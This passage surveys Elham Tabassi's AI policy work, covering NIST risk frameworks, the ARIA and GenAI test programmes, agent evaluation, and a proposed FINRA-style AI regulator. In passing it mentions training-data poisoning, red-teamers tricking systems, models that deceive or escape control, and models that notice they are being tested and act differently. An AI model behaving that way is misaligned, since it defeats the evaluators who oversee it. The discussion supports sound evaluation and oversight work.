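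The second draft, published in January 2025, gave more attention to open models and to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. If a model explains how to make a poison but the same instructions are easy to find online, its marginal risk is small. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it makes measurement harder because evaluators need to know how well people would have done without the model. Comparing each new model with the last can also hide a gradual increase in risk, because every step may look small.

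The institute also added advice for other companies in the supply chain, and appendices on evaluating models and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. President Trump revoked Biden's order days later, during the public comment period. AI 800-1 was still a draft when Tabassi left NIST. Her duties as chief technology officer included guidance of this kind, but she did not necessarily write it.

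### Synthetic content and secure software

NIST's report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* surveys ways to tell where an image, recording or text came from. Tabassi told the Washington AI Network about the two main approaches. One is to record the content's origin and history, for example in a watermark or in data attached to the file. The other is to examine the content itself for signs that a machine made it. She warned that knowing the origin does not make content trustworthy, since a genuine recording can still contain a lie. She also said that NIST's work did not cover misinformation.

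The guide to secure software development adds practices for building AI models to NIST's existing advice for programmers. Developers should, for instance, check training data for tampering, since an attacker who alters the data may be able to change how the model behaves. Tabassi publicly presented drafts of both documents, along with those of the Generative AI Profile and the standards plan, but presenting a draft is weaker evidence of authorship than being named on the document, as she is on the profile.

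### ARIA and GenAI

NIST also started two programmes to test AI systems directly. One of them, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), uses the three kinds of test that Tabassi had described that spring. Evaluators first test the model's claimed abilities, then red-team it, and finally have ordinary people use it under realistic conditions. Reva Schwartz, who co-wrote the Generative AI Profile, led ARIA.

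One scenario in the ARIA pilot asked a system to discuss television series without giving away the plot. This is a safe stand-in for any task in which a system must be helpful while withholding some information. In the model test, evaluators can ask prepared questions and check the answers. Red-teamers try to trick the system into revealing an ending. Ordinary users chat about the series and may find problems that a laboratory score alone could miss. The system might reveal an ending in response to a question no tester thought to ask, or be so cautious that it is useless.

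GenAI, which NIST announced on 29 April 2024, is a contest between programs that generate content and programs that detect machine-generated content. It began with text. Generators summarize sets of documents, and detectors judge whether a person or a machine wrote each summary. NIST can then test the detectors on the best generators' work, and the generators against the best detectors, so that both improve. Anyone who passed government vetting could enter, and Tabassi expected companies and universities of all sizes to take part.

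As with the fingerprint tests, NIST can check answers in GenAI because it knows who or what wrote each text. But a detector that does well on the test may still be unreliable in practice. Suppose it flags 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In a batch of 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written, it flags 45 of those and 95 by people, so people wrote about two-thirds of the essays it flags. GenAI also tests whether summaries look human, and Tabassi hoped it would look at their accuracy as well.

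### International work

Tabassi had attended standards meetings since 2005, and told Washington AI Network that people used to roll their eyes at the subject. By 2024 governments were passing AI laws that depended on standards that did not yet exist. NIST's plan for global engagement covered work before, during and after the writing of a standard, and aimed for one set of standards that would work across borders. Tabassi argued that this would help trade and science as well as safety. The plan emphasised cooperation more than the 2019 plan, which had warned about governments that favour domestic industry.

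She was also a vice-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance. NIST had based the framework's definition of an AI system on the OECD's and revised it after public comments, and the OECD then adopted some of the revisions. By the time of her October 2023 testimony, the United States and the European Union had agreed on a list of 65 key terms. Shared terms matter because evaluators in two countries can't compare their results if they mean different things by "robust".

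In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute founded an international network of similar bodies. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. In February 2026 they published a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST describes the consensus as preliminary, and it covers only automated testing, which Tabassi had said was necessary but could not reveal all the harm a system might do once people used it.

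## After NIST: the framework's fate and her case for a science of evaluation, 2025 and 2026

Tabassi started at Brookings on 10 March 2025, seven weeks after President Trump returned to office. She directs its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, set up in 2018 to study how governments should handle new technologies. She still held that post in August 2026, when she appeared on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Brookings' list of recent publications, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes a 16 October 2026 article she co-wrote on how countries evaluate AI models.

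### What became of her work in government

The new administration kept most of what Tabassi had helped build but changed its purpose. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, NIST's guidance was no longer tied to mandatory reporting. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, and focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

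In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. This would affect fairly little of version 1.0, which has a group of Govern outcomes on diversity in AI risk management teams and one Measure outcome on environmental impact. The Generative AI Profile has more on false information and energy use. The plan also gave NIST, CAISI and other agencies the lead in developing testbeds and a standard measurement science for AI, according to CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*. Tabassi's 2019 standards plan had recommended much the same thing.

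Some states have given the voluntary framework legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offers a similar defence to companies that follow the latest version of the main framework. A revision in Washington could therefore change what counts as a defence in these states without a vote by their legislatures. Bryan Choi's objection to Ohio's cybersecurity law applies here too.

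### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

In January 2026 Tabassi and nine co-authors published *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of what companies disclose about managing AI risk. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting scheme for it, with 39 questions in seven sections. The researchers read all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or studied the scheme.

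The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming or safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the largest model developers, which had the most resources to answer in detail, were vague about how their policies worked in practice or referred readers to documents they had already published.

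Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could truthfully answer that it tests for bias without disclosing that the tests had found a serious problem.

They recommended separate guidance for developers and deployers, a mix of structured and open questions, more quantitative measures, and examples of good answers. They also recommended that reports disclose which parts an independent auditor has checked and what the auditor found. To encourage participation, they suggested, governments and large customers could consider good reports when choosing suppliers. Of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the scheme, fewer than half submitted a report. The authors saw benefits for companies, such as finding gaps in their own policies, but they were studying disclosure and could not tell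 whether it had made any system safer.

### Why existing tests suit agents badly

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with little supervision to reach a goal, such as booking a trip or fixing a program. In October 2025, Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley brought together more than 40 experts for a workshop on how to test such systems. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues published the results in April 2026 as *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* Because it summarizes a workshop, it is weaker evidence of Tabassi's own opinions than her interviews are.

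A benchmark typically gives one accuracy score, but an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Suppose two agents each score 80% on ten tasks. The first always completes the same eight tasks and fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run. A business that needs one task done correctly five times in a row can rely on the first agent if the task is among its eight. The second will succeed all five times only about 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

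Longer tasks add to the difficulty because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't correct them. Agents also interact with people and other agents, whose behaviour evaluators simulate poorly. And an agent may score higher only because it uses more computing power on each answer, so a score reported without the cost of running the agent can mislead a buyer.

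Tabassi and colleagues suggested borrowing three checks from fields such as psychology and medicine:

- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the intended ability.
- **Content validity:** whether it covers the whole of that ability.
- **Predictive validity:** whether the score forecasts performance in real use.

The last is essentially how Tabassi tested her fingerprint scores. To test agents, evaluators would need environments that differ from those used in training, trials with real users, and monitoring after release. The workshop produced a list of research problems rather than a finished test. Its participants had not settled who should pay, but they thought grants alone were unlikely to support enough independent evaluators.

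### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The question of who pays became more urgent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

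Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Kat Duffy responded that month in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. The three thought that the general model could be reasonable but that it left five questions open. The table lists these questions beside the proposals that most directly address them.

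| Question | The problem | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay for their own evaluation, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Use only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", let industry pay for shared testing tools, and have public-interest institutions run the tests |
| National security | The body would hold secrets about every leading lab's unreleased models, and spies would target it | Let a small group with security clearances inform the tests but not write them, and set three levels of disclosure from the start |
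| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust a US body that tests only what companies and security agencies fear | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on rights such as privacy |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what outsiders can see, and employ much of the expertise | Tie multiyear funding to access, including to internal models, and create stable careers in evaluation |
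| Measurement | Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models, results omit their uncertainty, and systems change after testing | Certify processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional |

Their main proposal is to separate the money for rules, tools and testing. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. But in the Klonick and colleagues podcast, Duffy pointed out that a public representative may share the industry's interests, for example if their state's economy depends on the industry. Separate funding addresses this problem better than a rule about board seats. But the article doesn't specify who would supply the non-industry money, and a body that depends on it could run short of funds, as NIST had.

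The design also faces a constitutional objection. US courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if a government agency stays in charge. In 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the US market would be open to a similar challenge. A government agency could review each refusal before it took effect, but the agency would need its own AI testing experts, who are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues did not discuss this problem, which could limit their design as much as any of the five they listed.

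Tabassi said in the podcast that FINRA's appeal was that industry could act faster than a government body while the government kept an oversight role, but that it was neither perfect nor the only option. She also noted that the plan, as then described, did not cover all open-weight models. A developer outside the scheme could publish a model with the same dangerous abilities as one the body had just refused to approve.

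### Extreme risk

The tests Hassabis proposed for deceptive capabilities relate to one of the more extreme concerns about AI, that a system might deceive people and escape their control. The workshop summary Tabassi co-wrote deals with a more ordinary loss of control, in which agents act faster than people can review or stop them. It calls for research on alerts and interfaces that would keep human oversight effective.

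She is also one of 19 authors of Klein, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, in which Brookings scholars discuss AI's risks and possible regulation. The shared byline does not establish her own view on extinction. Her article with Nguyen and Duffy is clearer about priorities. They accepted testing for severe dangers, but argued that the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

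### Building the ruler while using it

In August 2026, Tabassi argued mainly that AI regulators lack the measurement science that other regulators could rely on. She said that when the US Food and Drug Administration began, randomised trials were more or less settled. An AI body would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", while the systems it measured kept changing. Evaluators often don't define what they are measuring, and speak of a model's "capability" without specifying at what, or under which conditions.

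Her history of the FDA is doubtful. The agency traces its regulatory role to a law of 1906, and from 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The British streptomycin trial that became a model for randomised trials in medicine was published in 1948, and Congress did not require well-controlled studies of effectiveness until 1962. Drug regulators therefore relied on poor methods of measurement for decades, and their demands for evidence helped to improve those methods. This weakens any case for waiting until the science is ready, though Tabassi doesn't make that case. She told Klonick and colleagues that the lack of clarity was "okay" and that people should start somewhere and improve the methods as they go. Her point about speed is stronger than her comparison with the FDA, since a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while an AI system may change.

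Her second concern was that when an evaluator announces that a model has passed, the public will assume it is safe. She said this had already worried her at NIST. If a model passes tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, parents may think it is suitable for a lonely teenager, although nobody tested for that. Kate Klonick, the podcast's host, compared the problem to thalidomide, a drug that looked safe until pregnant women who had taken it gave birth.

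Certifying a company's processes, as Tabassi and her co-authors proposed, would avoid permanently approving one version of a model. But the public could misread that certificate too, and it would share the AI Risk Management Framework's main weakness, which is that a good process does not guarantee a safe system. There is still a good case for inspecting processes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company monitors all its uses, and that some arise inside the company long before release. Testing only the final model would miss these. An inspector would have to check that the controls work, not just that the company has written them down.

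### When a benchmark becomes a gate

Tabassi also argued that regulation can make measurement worse. Once a model must pass a benchmark before release, developers have a reason to train for it, and passing a test is much easier than making a system safe. The questions may also have leaked into the training data, and outsiders often cannot check whether they have. If the regulator publishes the pass mark, a lab can test its models privately and submit only one it knows will pass.

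A hypothetical example shows how much the last of these can matter. A published test contains 100 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it complies with no more than five. A lab trains ten versions of a model, each of which would comply with 8% of such requests in general. Each version has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 86%. The lab can then submit a version that passed, even though it is no safer than the others.

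A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them often. This would make it harder to train for the test, but also harder for outside researchers to check whether the questions were any good. Secrecy would therefore conflict with the 2025 workshop's goal of transparent and reproducible evaluation methods. A regulator could compromise by publishing the method and old questions while withholding the current ones. Even a secret test may not be enough if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem that Apollo Research also raises.

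### Who would do the evaluating

In the long term, Tabassi wants to build a science of AI evaluation and a profession to practise it. She told Klonick and colleagues that evaluation could become an industry of its own, with talent and infrastructure, and that a business in it could "make a lot of money". In an article with Nguyen and Duffy, she also proposes scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluation does not become a stepping stone to a job at an AI company.

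The strongest objection is that AI companies already have great influence over who can evaluate their products. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. Academics often depend on companies for computing power, which affects the questions they study. Tabassi herself sits on the policy steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, according to her staff biography. It would be hard to staff a new profession entirely with people who have no industry connections.

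In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies to assess them. The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also wanted AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The conditions still allow the company being evaluated to pay an ordinary fee.

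Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's more detailed standard is too weak. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot remove evaluators' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report. His criticism shows why Tabassi and her co-authors wanted to bind companies to providing several years of access, but their proposal would not stop an individual evaluator from hoping for a better-paid job at a lab. A ban on taking such a job for some years would help, though it might deter some of the few qualified people.

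### Where the proposal stands

The White House has relied on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It does not appear to have created a FINRA-style body.

Some companies had already promised to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, for a first phase of this work. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the assessors credible but said that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Companies can still withdraw from voluntary commitments, a weakness that Tabassi,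 Nguyen and Duffy wanted to remove with multiyear agreements.
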